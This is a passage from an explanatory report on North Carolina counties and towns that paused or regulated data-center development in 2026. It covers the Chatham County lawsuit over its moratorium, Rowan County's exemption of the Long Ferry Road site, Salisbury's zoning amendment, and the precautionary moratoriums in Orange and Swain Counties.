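- **June 22:** The board held a second hearing and extended the pause.
- **May 27, 2027:** The extended moratorium expires, unless the town adopts new rules sooner.

The first pause was short enough for the simpler notice procedure, although the ordinance cites the fuller one for the May hearing too. The extension brought the total to a year, so the June hearing had to follow the fuller procedure. The Town of Hillsborough's *Town Board Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that eight residents spoke in June, all in support. Acting in two steps lets a town stop new applications first and then consider how much time it needs.

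Hillsborough's ordinance covers the required statements in some detail. The problems it lists include electricity, water, land, noise and pollution from diesel generators. It says that one alternative, amending the town's unified development ordinance (UDO) immediately, was impractical. The UDO, a single local law that combines zoning, subdivision and other development rules, did not mention data centers, and staff wanted time to define them and work out their effect on town utilities. The moratorium exempts server rooms that only support a hospital, office or similar use on the same site.

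Staff had 60 days, until August 21, to study the effects. The town would then consider text amendments "as soon as practicable." This would leave about nine months to draft and adopt them, with no interim deadlines.

A bigger weakness of the extension is that its ordinance doesn't clearly identify any new fact since May 27. The board adopted the extension on the 26th day of the first pause, mainly on the grounds that the town needs more time to study, which was already true in May. A developer challenging the moratorium would probably start with this weakness, though the town could answer that a second hearing produced a better-supported decision.

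### Why removing a permitted use is harder

During a moratorium, a county may want to remove data centers from a district's allowed uses. This is a form of down-zoning, which the General Assembly made very difficult in December 2024 when it overrode Governor Roy Cooper's veto of a hurricane relief bill. Local governments could previously down-zone land on their own initiative, but the law now requires written consent from every owner whose land would be down-zoned.

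ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit against Chatham County, quotes the full definition of down-zoning. A zoning change is a down-zoning if it lowers the density allowed on the land or reduces the permitted uses. Outside residential districts, it is also a down-zoning if it creates a nonconformity, which is a lot, building or use that was lawful before the change but no longer meets the rules.

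If 40 people own land in a county's heavy industrial district, where data centers are a permitted use, the commissioners would need all 40 to sign before they could remove data centers from the list of permitted uses. An owner who hopes to sell to a data center company has a reason to refuse. A moratorium needs no signatures because it leaves the list unchanged and only stops staff from processing applications temporarily.

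Counties have more freedom where their ordinances never allowed data centers. They can add the use to one district, with strict conditions, without taking away any use landowners already had. But if staff have been classifying data centers under a listed use, such as warehouses, a new rule against data centers could look like a down-zoning wherever that use is allowed.

State law is less clear on how far a county can go by adding conditions. A noise limit doesn't obviously reduce the permitted uses. Requiring a special use permit for a use previously allowed by right comes closer to reducing them, and Eco TIP West argued that it does.

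### Eco TIP West's suit against Chatham County

Eco TIP West filed its suit in Chatham County Superior Court on April 23, 2026. The company owns more than 400 acres in the Moncure Megasite, which the county had promoted for heavy industry. The county rezoned the megasite in 2018 to help it qualify for a state program of ready-to-build sites. The company planned to build a data center of about 750 MW there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. The county's ordinance allowed "data processing, hosting and related services" by right in the heavy industrial district if the site had public water and sewer.

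The complaint is one side's account, but it gives dates and documents for many of its central facts. In fall 2025 Duke Energy wanted confirmation that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29 the company's lawyer told the county attorney that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 p.m. The county issued an official zoning interpretation with a permit number that day. The next day, after the local utility confirmed that it could supply water and sewer service, the planning director confirmed in writing that the use was allowed by right.

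On January 20, 2026, the county commissioners added a moratorium to their meeting agenda and took it up that night. According to the complaint, the county manager told them it would not affect any active applications or projects. The manager suggested six to eight months, but the commissioners settled on a year. The company alleges that they had already decided in private and had recruited opponents of data centers to speak. It makes this allegation partly "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove.

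Twelve people spoke in favor of the moratorium at the hearing on February 11, and four spoke against it. Three of the opponents represented or worked for Eco TIP West. The fourth was Michael Smith, president of the county's economic development corporation, who said that 90% of the county's tax base was residential and that a new data center would bring a $2 billion investment and $12 million in additional tax revenue. The board adopted the moratorium unanimously. Chatham County (2026) announced the next day that it covered the unincorporated areas.

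#### The alleged defects

Eco TIP West's strongest procedural argument is probably that the county failed to state, as the statute requires, which alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate. In its ordinance, the county said only that it had looked at alternative solutions and found none. Hillsborough's explanation was short, but it went further than the county's.

Eco TIP West also argued that the ordinance imposed a moratorium on new regulations, when the statute allows one only on development approvals. It cited a sentence imposing a moratorium that would expire by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]" for data centers. The company's reading seems strained, because the phrase more naturally describes an event that would end the moratorium early, and another part of the ordinance said that all development approvals were subject to it. Hillsborough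 later used almost the same wording.

A more substantial objection was that the ordinance relied on data centers' use of electricity and water, which the county doesn't control. Duke and the state utilities commission decide how to supply the electricity, and a separate utility supplies the water. Chatham County also cites noise and air pollution on its moratorium page, and land-use rules can address those with setbacks and buffers. But the statute requires the reasons to be in the ordinance, so the additional reasons on the website may not help the county.

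The company said a year was too long because the county could amend its zoning text in less than 90 days. The county planned four months of study and another six to eight to amend the text. Ninety days might be enough for the formal steps, but it would leave little time to decide what the rules should be, so the company's argument looks weaker.

Eco TIP West argued more broadly that the moratorium had begun an illegal down-zoning. The down-zoning law forbids a local government even to "initiate" a down-zoning without the owners' consent, and the county manager had told the commissioners that new standards would remove data centers from the by-right category. If a court accepted this argument, counties could rarely pause a use their ordinances already allowed while they prepared to restrict it. A court might hesitate to read the down-zoning law in a way that limits the moratorium law so much.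 It could decide that studying the rules is lawful and wait to see what the county adopts.

#### The claim of exemption

The company also argued that its project was exempt even if the moratorium was valid. It attached invoices for $11,313,768 and listed 13 county and local approvals from 2022 and 2023 for work such as demolition, grading and water connections. It also listed several state permits.

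The timing is a problem for the company because the county did not confirm in writing that a data center was allowed until October 2025, long after most of the permits on the list. A grading permit for an industrial park allows the owner to move earth, and the county could argue that it does not cover what the owner eventually builds. Eco TIP West anticipated this argument, saying that state law counts demolition and grading as development and that it had been working toward the data center since 2022.

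The company claimed separately that the October zoning document gave it a vested right immediately, without further spending. That claim depends on whether a zoning interpretation is a permit. The county gave the document a permit number but also called it an interpretation. It qualifies under the statute only if it was an approval the company needed before starting work, but the company had requested it mainly to satisfy Duke.

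Eco TIP West had also filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, before that day's vote, and claimed permit choice on this basis. A county official removed the plan from a review meeting the following week. Two details of the statute weaken this claim. The statute protects applications filed before the moratorium's "effective date," and the company filed its plan on that date. It also says that permit choice applies when processing resumes, but the company wanted the county to continue processing its plan immediately.

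The company had asked the county on March 2 to recognize the exemption. The county attorney replied on March 17 that the planning department had carefully reviewed the request and determined that the project was not exempt. The complaint alleges that the reply gave no explanation and that the planning department had no authority to decide.

The suit asked the court to void the moratorium and confirm that the project was exempt, as North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reported. It also sought damages and attorney's fees. Under North Carolina law, a court must award fees against a local government that violates the permit choice rules or an unambiguous limit on its authority. In other land-use cases, the judge decides whether to award them.

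### What the ruling means for other counties

By mid-September 2026 a state judge had ruled for the company, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The headline describes an exemption for one developer, but Law360 also wrote that the judge "rejected" the moratorium. If the judge exempted only that developer, Chatham's moratorium still applies to everyone else until February 11, 2027. There appears to have been no appeal or settlement by early December.

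The superior court's ruling binds only the parties to the case, so a judge in another county can interpret the same statute differently. A published decision from the North Carolina Court of Appeals would bind trial courts across the state.

Its persuasive value depends on the grounds for the exemption. An exemption based on $11 million of spending would matter mainly to counties where a developer is already at work on a site, and would mean little for a place such as Hillsborough if no project there had reached that stage. An exemption based on the zoning letter alone would matter far more, because planning offices routinely answer questions about what the zoning allows and would have to be much more careful if a quick answer could protect a project from later rules.

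If the court found the ordinance's statements inadequate, other counties with similar statements could hold new hearings and adopt ordinances with fuller ones. Doing so would not help if a higher court agreed that pausing a by-right use begins an illegal down-zoning. None of these outcomes would settle which permanent rules a county can adopt after its moratorium ends.

Some local governments had already decided that a moratorium was too legally risky. Sanford and Lee County, just south of Chatham, said one would create a "legal quagmire" and updated their rules instead, WFAE reported in August. Laissle (2026) reported that Forsyth also rejected a moratorium over legal concerns around the end of September.

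Other local governments went ahead with moratoriums. Chowan County's commissioners debated the possibility of a lawsuit on November 23 before voting 3–2 for a one-year moratorium that exempts projects with existing valid approvals.

Amanda Robertson, who chairs Chatham County's board of commissioners, spoke at an October 28 event where local leaders and environmental activists called on Governor Stein to impose a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The county also kept working on its own rules. Stuckey (2026) reported on December 1 in *Chatham County Roundup* that the commissioners had recently held a public hearing on how to address data center development.

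## Rowan County: a moratorium that exempted the disputed site

Chatham County tried to apply its moratorium to the project that had prompted it, and the developer sued. Rowan County's commissioners exempted their most disputed project before they voted. It is a possible data center campus of nearly 400 acres on Long Ferry Road, about a mile off Interstate 85 near Salisbury. By the time most of its opponents heard of it, the commissioners had already changed the zoning, and the developer needed no further vote from them. (Rowan County, Kentucky, adopted a separate data center moratorium in 2026.)

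### How the farm became a data center site

The Carlton family had owned the land for generations. Red Rock Developments of Columbia, South Carolina, wanted to build six "shell" buildings there, finished on the outside and left empty until tenants signed. The county's Planning Board unanimously backed the rezoning in April 2022, according to the Salisbury Post's *Planning Board votes in favor of rezoning for 380-acre industrial park* (2022).

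The commissioners approved it on June 20, also unanimously. They moved about 384 acres from rural agricultural zoning to a conditional industrial district, according to the Salisbury Post's *Commissioners approve rezoning for planned Long Ferry Road industrial park* (2022). The plan provided 2.66 million square feet for manufacturing, transportation and wholesale businesses but did not include data centers.

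Three residents spoke against the rezoning, mainly over traffic and the loss of farmland. One of them, Megan Johnston, also objected that nobody could tell her who the tenants would be. Vice-chairman Jim Greene conceded that "nobody wants economic development beside their house" but said the tax revenue would take care of a lot of schools. Board chair Greg Edds said industry keeps residential taxes low.

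Red Rock returned in 2024 and asked to add data centers to the list of uses. Its senior vice president, Todd Ward, said someone had approached the company about putting one on the site because few places in the region could take a large one. He told the Planning Board that a data center might bring fewer jobs but "drives the taxes through the roof."

The request covered every building on the property. Noise was one of the larger concerns. The Salisbury Post's *Planning board recommends change to potential usages in Red Rock development* (2024) reported that county staff, a Planning Board member and a neighbor all raised it. Ward replied that a data center would have to obey the same noise ordinance as anyone else. That ordinance allowed 70 decibels by day and 65 between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

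A nighttime limit of 65 decibels is loose for farmland. If the county measures in dBA, the limit is 5 dB above the level that Salisbury's staff later considered for a site beside an interstate, and about 30 dB above a quiet rural night. One board member said he did not know what 65 decibels was and doubted that the board could choose a better number. The board unanimously recommended the change in June 2024.

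The commissioners' final vote is harder to date. The county's timeline shows mailings in June and August 2024 about hearings to add data centers, according to Alfini's WSOC TV report, *Neighbors protest a potential data center development in Rowan County* (2026). But the report also says the county rezoned the property "in the fall," apparently meaning fall 2025, as does Hoodline's *Quiet Salisbury Farmland Faces Data Center Invasion As Neighbors Revolt* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Charlotte Observer reporting. Both dates could be right. The county says the commissioners held three zoning hearings on the site, so they may have approved the industrial park in 2022, added data centers in 2024, and amended the plan again in 2025.

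In November 2025, EDC Charlotte LLC bought the property for about $174 million, or roughly $440,000 an acre. Red Rock had expected to spend about $200 million on the entire industrial park, according to the Salisbury Post's *Commissioners amend incentive agreement for industrial park* (2022). A buyer planning ordinary warehouses would be unlikely to pay nearly that much for the land alone. EDC Charlotte gave an address in Darien, Connecticut, and the Charlotte Observer linked it to Edged, a national data center operator.

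### Six hearings and the neighbors who had not heard

Opposition grew quickly in March 2026, a year when Rowan was also electing commissioners. A petition against the project drew nearly 3,000 signatures, and a fundraiser for outreach and possible legal costs raised about $1,200. Residents complained at the commissioners' meeting on March 16. The Charlotte Observer quoted Edds telling residents, "watch my lips, there is no data center deal."

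He may well have been right that no tenant had signed, but that did little to reassure people who could see a data center company's name behind the purchase. In Salisbury Post excerpts that the county Democratic Party reproduced on its website (Rowan County Democrats, 2026), Edds recalled that Red Rock had asked about data centers in 2024 and the board had been open to them. "There was not all this angst back then," he said. The party also posted video of the meeting.

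In a March 26 statement, Rowan County (2026) said that a developer was evaluating the land for a data center campus, that nobody had identified an end user, and that the county had offered no incentives to any data center company or developer. It also said that the use needed no further approval from the commissioners, though two days earlier Hoodline had described public hearings as one of the next hurdles. The developer still needed permits and utility connections, which staff and outside agencies would handle.

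The claim about incentives may be accurate even though the county once promised public money for the same site. In 2022 the commissioners agreed to reimburse Red Rock up to $4.2 million for roads, water and sewer lines, but they later made the payment depend on completion of the first two buildings. Red Rock probably never met that condition, since neighbors described the site as farmland until the recent construction.

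The county also said it had held six properly noticed zoning hearings since 2021, three before the Planning Board and three before the commissioners. (Ten days earlier, county manager Aaron Church had counted eight.) State law didn't require the Planning Board hearings, which the county adds for transparency. For all six, the county put signs on Long Ferry Road, published notices in the Salisbury Post and mailed letters to adjoining landowners.

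Neighbors gave Alfini a different account. "Nobody ever heard one word about a data center," said Carol Malone, who lives near the site. Rick Mahaley, who lives across the road, said the county claimed to have sent 35 letters "and none of us got them." Sal Cerbone went door to door asking whether people had heard about a data center or a rezoning meeting, and said they overwhelmingly signed to say they had not.

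The public record supports the county on the narrow question of whether it gave notice. In 2024 Shane Stewart, the planner handling Red Rock's request, treated it as a rezoning because a text amendment would have required only a newspaper notice. The Salisbury Post named a neighbor, Ricky Mahaley, among those who raised the issue of data center noise at the Planning Board that June. He is probably the same man who told Alfini that he had attended a meeting about the property. His complaint may have been mostly about the silence in the months before construction.

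At most four of the six hearings could have dealt with a data center, because the first two, in 2022, concerned an industrial park for manufacturing, transportation and wholesale trade. Mailed notice also reaches few people. It goes to adjoining owners, which under state law includes those directly across a street, but a family half a mile down Long Ferry Road would have had to notice a sign or read the legal notices. Many of those who signed the petition probably did not qualify for a letter.

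Timing probably mattered even more. In 2024 the request was one more item in a list of industrial uses, and the site had no buyer or construction. By spring 2026 there was a buyer, and neighbors could hear the machinery every day. Mahaley said dust from the site had sent him to the doctor weekly for three weeks. Residents have little reason to attend a hearing held before anyone knows the tenant, and this one was also their last chance to influence the commissioners' decision.

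### The hearing on April 20

On April 6 the commissioners announced a hearing on a one-year moratorium. The Rowan County Board of Commissioners' *Legislative Hearing Notice* (2026) listed seven tax parcels as exempt, all belonging to EDC Charlotte LLC. It cited the exemptions in the moratorium statute and North Carolina common law, but did not identify the permit, plan or spending that protected the site.

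That omission matters because buying the land would not have exempted the site, and the rezoning alone may not have either. The commissioners also exempted the parcels as a whole, which seems to cover any data center built there, not only a design the county had reviewed. They had good reason to be cautious, though, because a company that had just spent $174 million on the land could easily afford a lawsuit.

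More than 100 people came to the April 20 meeting, according to the Salisbury Post's *RoCo passes data center moratorium, over 100 residents express data center opposition*. They began protesting outside the county administration building at 5 p.m., an hour before the meeting. They supported the moratorium but wanted it to cover Long Ferry Road.

The commissioners set aside one hour for public comment, allowed each speaker up to three minutes and banned signs. WFAE's *Rowan County approves one-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 30 residents spoke against the work at Long Ferry Road. Mark Ortiz, one of the organizers, later told Carolina Public Press (2026) that the closest neighbors worried most about noise, water and heat from the buildings. He said others objected to AI and cryptocurrency themselves.

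Edds told the audience that state law kept the Long Ferry Road project out of the moratorium. He also said that crews there were preparing ground for a power substation, which would serve any kind of development on the site. That is true of substations in general, but a warehouse park needs a small fraction of the power a data center campus does, so a large substation would strongly suggest that the owner planned a data center.

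The project also had support from officials in Spencer, to the north, and East Spencer, to the south, two small towns whose expected growth areas include the site. The officials were excited about the tax base and the prospect of better roads and public facilities, according to a late-April Salisbury Post article that Rowan County Democrats excerpted.

The moratorium item took 2 hours and 41 minutes, judging by the timecodes on the meeting video. Commissioner Craig Pierce walked out before the vote. Rowan County Democrats, a partisan source, said he used vulgar language as he left. The remaining commissioners voted unanimously for the moratorium, but Pierce's absence meant the board would have to vote again.

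### Why the board voted twice

Under General Statute 153A-45, county commissioners can normally adopt an ordinance at the meeting where they first consider it only if every board member approves, so a single absence prevents adoption that day. If only a majority approves, the commissioners consider the ordinance again at their next regular meeting, where a majority of the votes cast is enough.

Rowan has five commissioners, so with Pierce gone the moratorium could get at most four votes. Under the general rule, it had passed its first vote but was not yet law.

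However, the same statute exempts any ordinance that requires a public hearing before adoption. A one-year moratorium requires a hearing, and the board had just held one. On a plain reading, a majority on April 20 should have been enough, even after Pierce left.

The county may have overlooked the exception, or the board's own rules of procedure may be stricter. The county may also have decided that a second vote would cost less than defending its procedure in court. If so, Eco TIP West's suit against Chatham County, filed three days after Rowan's first vote, may have influenced that decision.

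The commissioners adopted the ordinance on May 4, the date given in their *Notice of Expert Presentation* (2026). Many other accounts, including WFAE's and the dataset *North Carolina Moratoria*, date the moratorium to the first vote, two weeks earlier. The difference would matter mainly to a developer who applied in between, and there is no sign that anyone did.

If the one-year moratorium runs from adoption, it ends in early May 2027. It does not apply inside Salisbury, Spencer, East Spencer or Rowan's other towns.

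### The study so far

Section V(1) of the ordinance directs the commissioners to study the potential benefits and impacts of data centers. They started by inviting residents to a July 20 hearing to describe their concerns and say what standards they wanted in the zoning ordinance (Rowan County Board of Commissioners, *Data Center Moratorium Legislative Hearing Notice*, 2026). As in April, the hearing was limited to one hour in total and three minutes per speaker. Residents could also send written comments until July 17.

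The request for standards gave residents a more useful role than they had in April. Speakers could ask for a lower nighttime noise limit, a setback in feet or a cap on daily water use, and the planning staff could write any of these into a draft.

Industry experts presented to the board on August 17. The board had asked them to cover some or all of a list of topics, including the economic and community benefits of data centers, their energy use, and ways to reduce noise and other effects on neighbors. Residents could comment only during the regular comment period at the start of the meeting, so opponents had to respond to the experts before hearing them.

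The discussion that night covered possible standards and incentives for data center projects, according to Govly's *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026), a summary from a company that tracks public contracts. In March the county had stressed that it had offered no incentives. The discussion doesn't commit the board to offering any, but it suggests that at least some commissioners were thinking about how to attract data centers as well as restrict them. Govly also noted the board's emphasis on community consensus.

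The county appears to have produced no draft rules by early December, seven months into the moratorium, and the board has not committed to writing any. In its August notice, the board said it was considering what amendments, "if any," the zoning ordinance needed. If the board wants new rules before the moratorium ends, staff would need a draft by about February 2027, because the Planning Board's review and another hearing could take two or three months.

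New zoning standards may do little for the people who asked for the moratorium. EDC Charlotte already has land where the county allows data centers, and removing that use would be a down-zoning, which requires the owner's consent. The general noise ordinance looks more promising. Ward told the Planning Board in 2024 that it would apply to a data center like any other use. If the commissioners lowered the nighttime limit for the whole county, the new limit would probably apply on Long Ferry Road, though every factory and warehouse in the county's jurisdiction would also have to meet it.

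### Long Ferry Road since the vote

Work on the site was under way by spring 2026. In April the county still knew of no end user, according to the Salisbury Post's *No end user* (2026). The newspaper obtained county correspondence about utilities, fire protection and power for the site, and about the possible annexation of the land by Spencer and East Spencer.

Annexation would give the towns control of the zoning, so any rules the county wrote during its moratorium would no longer apply to the land. Officials in both towns had welcomed the idea of a data center. Town officials would also make any remaining decisions about the site, and neighbors who live outside the towns cannot vote in town elections.

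In November 2026, the industry directory Baxtel still listed the campus as planned, with Duke Energy Carolinas as its power supplier and a second site on Long Ferry Road as an expansion (Baxtel's *Edged Energy*). In September, the directory had given the second quarter of 2028 as the expected opening of the campus, which it called CLT02. Such openings are often delayed, especially when a project has no announced tenant.

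Edged has money to build, having raised nearly $2 billion for its American data centers in 2026 by late May. It highlighted Atlanta, Chicago and Council Bluffs, Iowa, as markets, so Rowan County may not be an immediate priority. That is weak evidence, because a company often finances a campus only after a customer commits to it.

The county's March statement did not include the campus's capacity, but the 2022 plan and the power density of other data centers allow a rough estimate. Edged's new data center in Mesa, Arizona, has 36 MW in 210,000 square feet. At that density, the 2.66 million square feet in the 2022 plan would hold about 456 MW. At the density of the smaller data center that Flexential has proposed in Salisbury, the same space would hold about 366 MW. Edged could build much less than the plan allows, or pack the computers more tightly, so the estimate mainly shows that the site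 has room for a hyperscale campus.

Edged advertises its cooling as "waterless." If the company uses the same design here, that would address one of the petition's main complaints, but not the neighbors' worries about power and noise. As of early December, the owner needed no further vote by the commissioners to build a data center.

### Flexential's proposal inside Salisbury

The county moratorium does not apply to Flexential's proposed data center because the site, about 94 acres on Henderson Grove Church Road, is inside Salisbury's city limits. Trammell Crow, a property developer, would build the data center for Flexential, a Colorado company that runs two others in Charlotte and one in Morrisville. Flexential rents space and computing services to many customers. It said its Charlotte sites serve 336 of them and that its typical customers include banks, schools, law firms and local governments.

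Salisbury acted in the opposite order from the county. Trammell Crow applied in October 2025 for a text amendment to add data centers to the city's land development ordinance. City staff spent months on research, including talks with other communities that have data centers. They also held a public meeting on April 14, 2026, which the law did not require. On June 2, the city council passed the amendment, which limits the size, noise and water use of data centers. Anne Little, the city's community engagement director, told Carolina Public Press that the amendment was a framework and not an "open door."

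After the amendment, Flexential's building still needs a conditional rezoning, which requires another community meeting, a Planning Board review, and a public hearing and vote by the council. Flexential would have to repeat the whole process if it later wanted to change the plan substantially. Residents on Long Ferry Road had wanted a similar chance to comment once they knew which company was coming.

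Some residents also criticized Salisbury's process. At the April meeting, officials and company representatives gave presentations and then answered questions at tables around the room. The critics wanted an open forum where everyone could hear every question and answer. The City of Salisbury replied that the format let people stay as long as they liked and speak directly to the experts. It did, but residents could not question the company in front of the whole room.

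In a late April opinion piece for the Salisbury Post, Samatha Hasprel argued that the two projects should be judged separately. She accused the county of doing the bare legal minimum to notify people, which seems a little harsh given the courtesy hearings and the extra mailing in 2024. She was undecided about Flexential but credited the city with engaging residents. Hasprel put Flexential's demand at 36 MW, while the company, in written answers, put its total draw from the utility at 55 MW. The smaller figure may exclude cooling and other equipment besides the computers.

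Residents asked Flexential for a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as local hiring or money for parks. The company declined, saying that such agreements are typically for "much larger, mega data center campuses." By that reasoning, Edged's larger campus would be a good candidate for one, but the commissioners have already granted the zoning and have little left to bargain with.

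Salisbury's council still has that leverage over Flexential. The city estimated in April that approving a specific project could take three to four months. The council does not appear to have voted on the building by early December.

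## Orange and Swain Counties: moratoriums as a precaution

Rowan County's commissioners acted after a developer already had the zoning it needed. Orange and Swain Counties voted for their moratoriums a day later, on April 21, 2026, when neither had a known data center project. The two counties have little else in common. Orange has about 150,000 people, a large public university and a detailed unified development ordinance. Swain has about 14,000 people and no zoning outside Bryson City, the county seat, and most of its land is national park or national forest.

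### Whether anyone had applied

Orange County had no large-scale data centers. County attorney John Roberts spoke of an application at the April hearing only as something staff might receive, according to WFAE's *Orange County passes one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). The county's announcement of the vote (Orange County, 2026) doesn't mention a project either. This is fairly good evidence that no application was pending, because a pending one would have been the county's best argument for urgency, but a developer could have contacted the planning office without applying.

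Developers were active nearby. Chatham County, to the south, had the 750 MW project, and Microsoft was building a data center in Person County, to the north (Bae, 2026, *Orange County leaders consider pause on new data-center projects*).

Reports differ on whether companies had contacted Swain County. Smoky Mountain News' *Swain public hearing brings moratorium support, data center opposition* reported that public records showed the commissioners had received no communication from corporate owners of data centers. But WFAE's *Swain County joins the list of WNC communities considering a temporary ban* reported that a recent email from Paces Technologies asking about the county's zoning rules had alarmed the commissioners, who called Paces a large tech company.

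Both accounts can be true if Paces does not own data centers. A company called Paces sells software that helps energy and data center developers find sites, and it needs local zoning rules to do so. If that company sent the email, it may have been routinely collecting data, or a client may have been considering Swain. Either way, the email was an inquiry about rules, not an application.

### Orange County's route to a moratorium

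On March 5, Orange County's commissioners unanimously asked staff to evaluate the effects of large data centers. Staff reported back on March 17 on electricity demand, water use, water quality, compatibility with nearby land uses, environmental effects and residents' utility bills. Bae reported that staff considered only a few areas of the county suitable for data centers and wanted more study.

John Rees, a Chapel Hill resident, emailed the commissioners a few hours before that presentation (Rees 2026, *Data Center agenda item*). He worried that an operator might run backup generators whenever grid power became expensive, and asked the county to define what counts as an emergency. Diesel power usually costs much more than grid power, so such use would probably be rare, but a definition would be easy to write. Board chair Jean Hamilton replied a week later that staff were preparing a hearing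 for April 21 and starting an amendment to the UDO.

Everyone who spoke at the hearing supported the pause. Ashley Parker, who farms north of Hillsborough, told the commissioners that the state had just had its third-driest first quarter since 1895. The commissioners approved the pause 6–0 after little discussion, with Sally Greene absent. "We have heard enough about the negative effects," Hamilton told the local news outlet Chapelboro, adding that a year would let the county see where data centers fit and regulate them like other land uses.

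#### What counts as large-scale

The moratorium stops the county from approving the construction or expansion of any "large-scale data center." In its announcement, the county explains the term by listing AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines, data processing facilities and "similar large-scale operations," but gives no minimum size in megawatts or square feet. Clay County set a 2 MW threshold in its ban.

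The list clearly covers a 500 MW campus and not a server closet in a dentist's office, but it's unclear whether it covers a small facility such as a 3 MW building. The UDO doesn't resolve this because it doesn't mention data centers.

Roberts considered that gap the main problem. He told the board that without a definition, "there are no standards that can be applied" to a data center, and that staff would have difficulty with any application.

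Roberts also said that few places in the county had enough water for a large data center. This weakens the case for urgency only a little, because a water shortage mostly rules out evaporative cooling. A developer willing to pay for dry cooling could consider many more sites.

Emily Sutton, director of the Haw River Assembly, a watershed group, told Chapelboro that the state doesn't require permits for water withdrawals, so a data center could "stick a pipe into Jordan Lake" and take as much as it wanted. Jordan Lake is a poor example because it is a federal reservoir and the state allocates its drinking water supply. Elsewhere, large users generally have to register and report their withdrawals. But registration gives the state little power to refuse them, so Sutton's broader point about weak state controls holds for many rivers.

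#### The drafting schedule

According to WFAE, Orange County's moratorium ends in April 2027. It doesn't apply inside towns that control their own land use, and Hillsborough later adopted its own moratorium.

County staff do not appear to have published draft rules by early December, which leaves them very little time. Orange County's *2026 Review / Public Hearing Schedule* lists the steps for county-initiated amendments. A draft may go first to a committee of the Planning Board, then to a development advisory committee, then to the full Planning Board for a recommendation, and then to the commissioners for a hearing, where they can vote the same night.

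A draft that started on December 2, 2026, could reach the commissioners in April 2027 at the earliest. At the same pace, a draft that started in January would reach them in May, after the moratorium had expired. Staff might save a couple of weeks by skipping the first committee, which the schedule requires only "if applicable." Otherwise the commissioners would have to extend the moratorium or let it expire before they had closed the gap in the UDO.

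### The hearing in Bryson City

Swain County's discussion began at a January 20 meeting, when Tanner Lawson, the commissioners' vice chair, passed on a suggestion from a resident, Courtney Dills, that the county buy the old airport property to keep high-impact industry off it. Commissioners briefly discussed an ordinance against data centers in early February, and interest grew after Canton adopted its moratorium that month.

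About 140 people came to the hearing on March 31, filling the seats in the county administration building and spilling into the hallway. Commissioners told Blue Ridge Public Radio (BPR), whose report WFAE carried, that it was the most crowded public meeting they had ever seen there. Some people came from the Qualla Boundary, the land of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, part of which lies in Swain County. *North Carolina Moratoria* counts 34 speakers. Smoky Mountain News reported almost two hours of comments, while WFAE reported more than two.

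Several speakers objected to data centers by recalling earlier losses of land. The federal government forced most of the Cherokee out of the region in the 1830s, and a century later farm families had to leave to make way for Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Other speakers talked about logging and mining companies that had taken what they wanted from Appalachia. They all objected to outsiders deciding what happens to the land, and a noise limit or a better cooling system would not address that objection.

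Carla Piercy gave a more specific warning, saying she had heard the data center at Marble, in Cherokee County, from her sister's house on a mountain miles away. Her account is consistent with complaints from the mine's neighbors since 2022.

Celia Baker, who has worked in data security and information technology for more than 30 years, received a standing ovation. She told the commissioners that developers target poor rural counties with low taxes and plentiful natural resources "because they are coming in to exploit that." Her description of what developers look for is plausible, since cheap land and water lower their costs. But developers have also proposed large data centers in Charlotte and Chatham County, neither of which is a poor rural area, so poverty can't be their main criterion, and access to power probably matters more.

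Other objections resembled those in the rest of the state. In a letter published in Smoky Mountain News, Swain resident Mary Buranosky urged support for a moratorium, arguing that data centers create few permanent jobs and bring noise, pollution and electronic waste (Buranosky, in *Letters to the Editor*).

Some of the circulating figures were too high. Smoky Mountain News described a hyperscale data center as drawing around 100 MW and using 5 million gallons of water a day. Removing 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation takes a little under a million gallons a day. A campus using 5 million gallons a day would more likely draw around 500 MW.

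Fred Crawford, a land surveyor from Whittier, supported the pause but was mainly concerned with the wording. He had seen developers use loopholes in badly written restrictions, and he suggested borrowing from counties that already had rules. He also proposed a citizens' committee to draft the ordinance. Anne Herzog backed the idea, and several people immediately volunteered.

Only one speaker, former Bryson City alderman candidate W. Kent Maxey, opposed the moratorium. He asked whether the county was "about to say no to something that we fully do not understand yet." He was worried about the permanent ban that others kept mentioning, which he said the county could not undo. Audience members shouted and jeered while he spoke.

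Lawson told BPR that he agreed with what he saw as the majority opinion in the county. "As a whole, I don't see a benefit to it," he said.

### What the turnout shows about wider opinion

Lawson may have been right about the majority, but the hearing can't prove it. The 140 people who attended were about 1% of the county's population, and they chose to come. Even if all of them supported the pause, the other 99% could have been strongly in favor, mildly opposed or unaware of the issue. A survey of 140 randomly chosen residents would be far better evidence of county opinion.

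Anyone else with doubts had a good reason to stay quiet after hearing the reaction to Maxey. The number of speakers is also a little misleading, because more than a handful had put their names down thinking they were signing an attendance sheet.

Almost no one opposed the moratorium, partly because there was no project. At Chatham County's hearing, three of the four people who spoke against a moratorium represented or worked for the developer. Swain had no developer to send speakers, and no landowner there is known to have had a sale at risk. Orange County's hearing may have been one-sided for the same reason.

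Turnout is better evidence of how strongly some people feel. People made the effort to fill a government building on a Tuesday evening, and a commissioner in a county of 14,000 can expect many of them to remember the vote. The speakers also gave the board useful information, including Piercy's account of the noise and Crawford's warning about loopholes.

### "High-impact facilities"

Swain's commissioners unanimously adopted the 12-month moratorium on April 21. They also voted to create two committees of residents to guide the research and the new rules, as Crawford and Herzog had asked.

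The county had advertised the hearing in the Smoky Mountain Times as covering "high-impact facilities," including but not limited to data centers, cryptocurrency mines, server farms and similar uses. The ordinance is narrower, covering any data center, cryptocurrency mine "or other high-impact data processing facility" in the unincorporated areas. Cherokee County had used "high-impact" more broadly in 2023, to include asphalt plants.

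Swain's moratorium applies to data centers of any size, while Orange's applies only to large ones. In Swain, a local business would have to wait to put up even a small building for servers. Swain's ordinance does exempt facilities that already have permits, applications the county approved before the vote, and interior renovations that don't add capacity or change the outside appearance or noise.

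Under the ordinance's schedule, the county would study the effects of data centers for six months and draft rules in months six and seven. It would take public comments and hold workshops in months seven through 10, then use the last two months for hearings and a vote.

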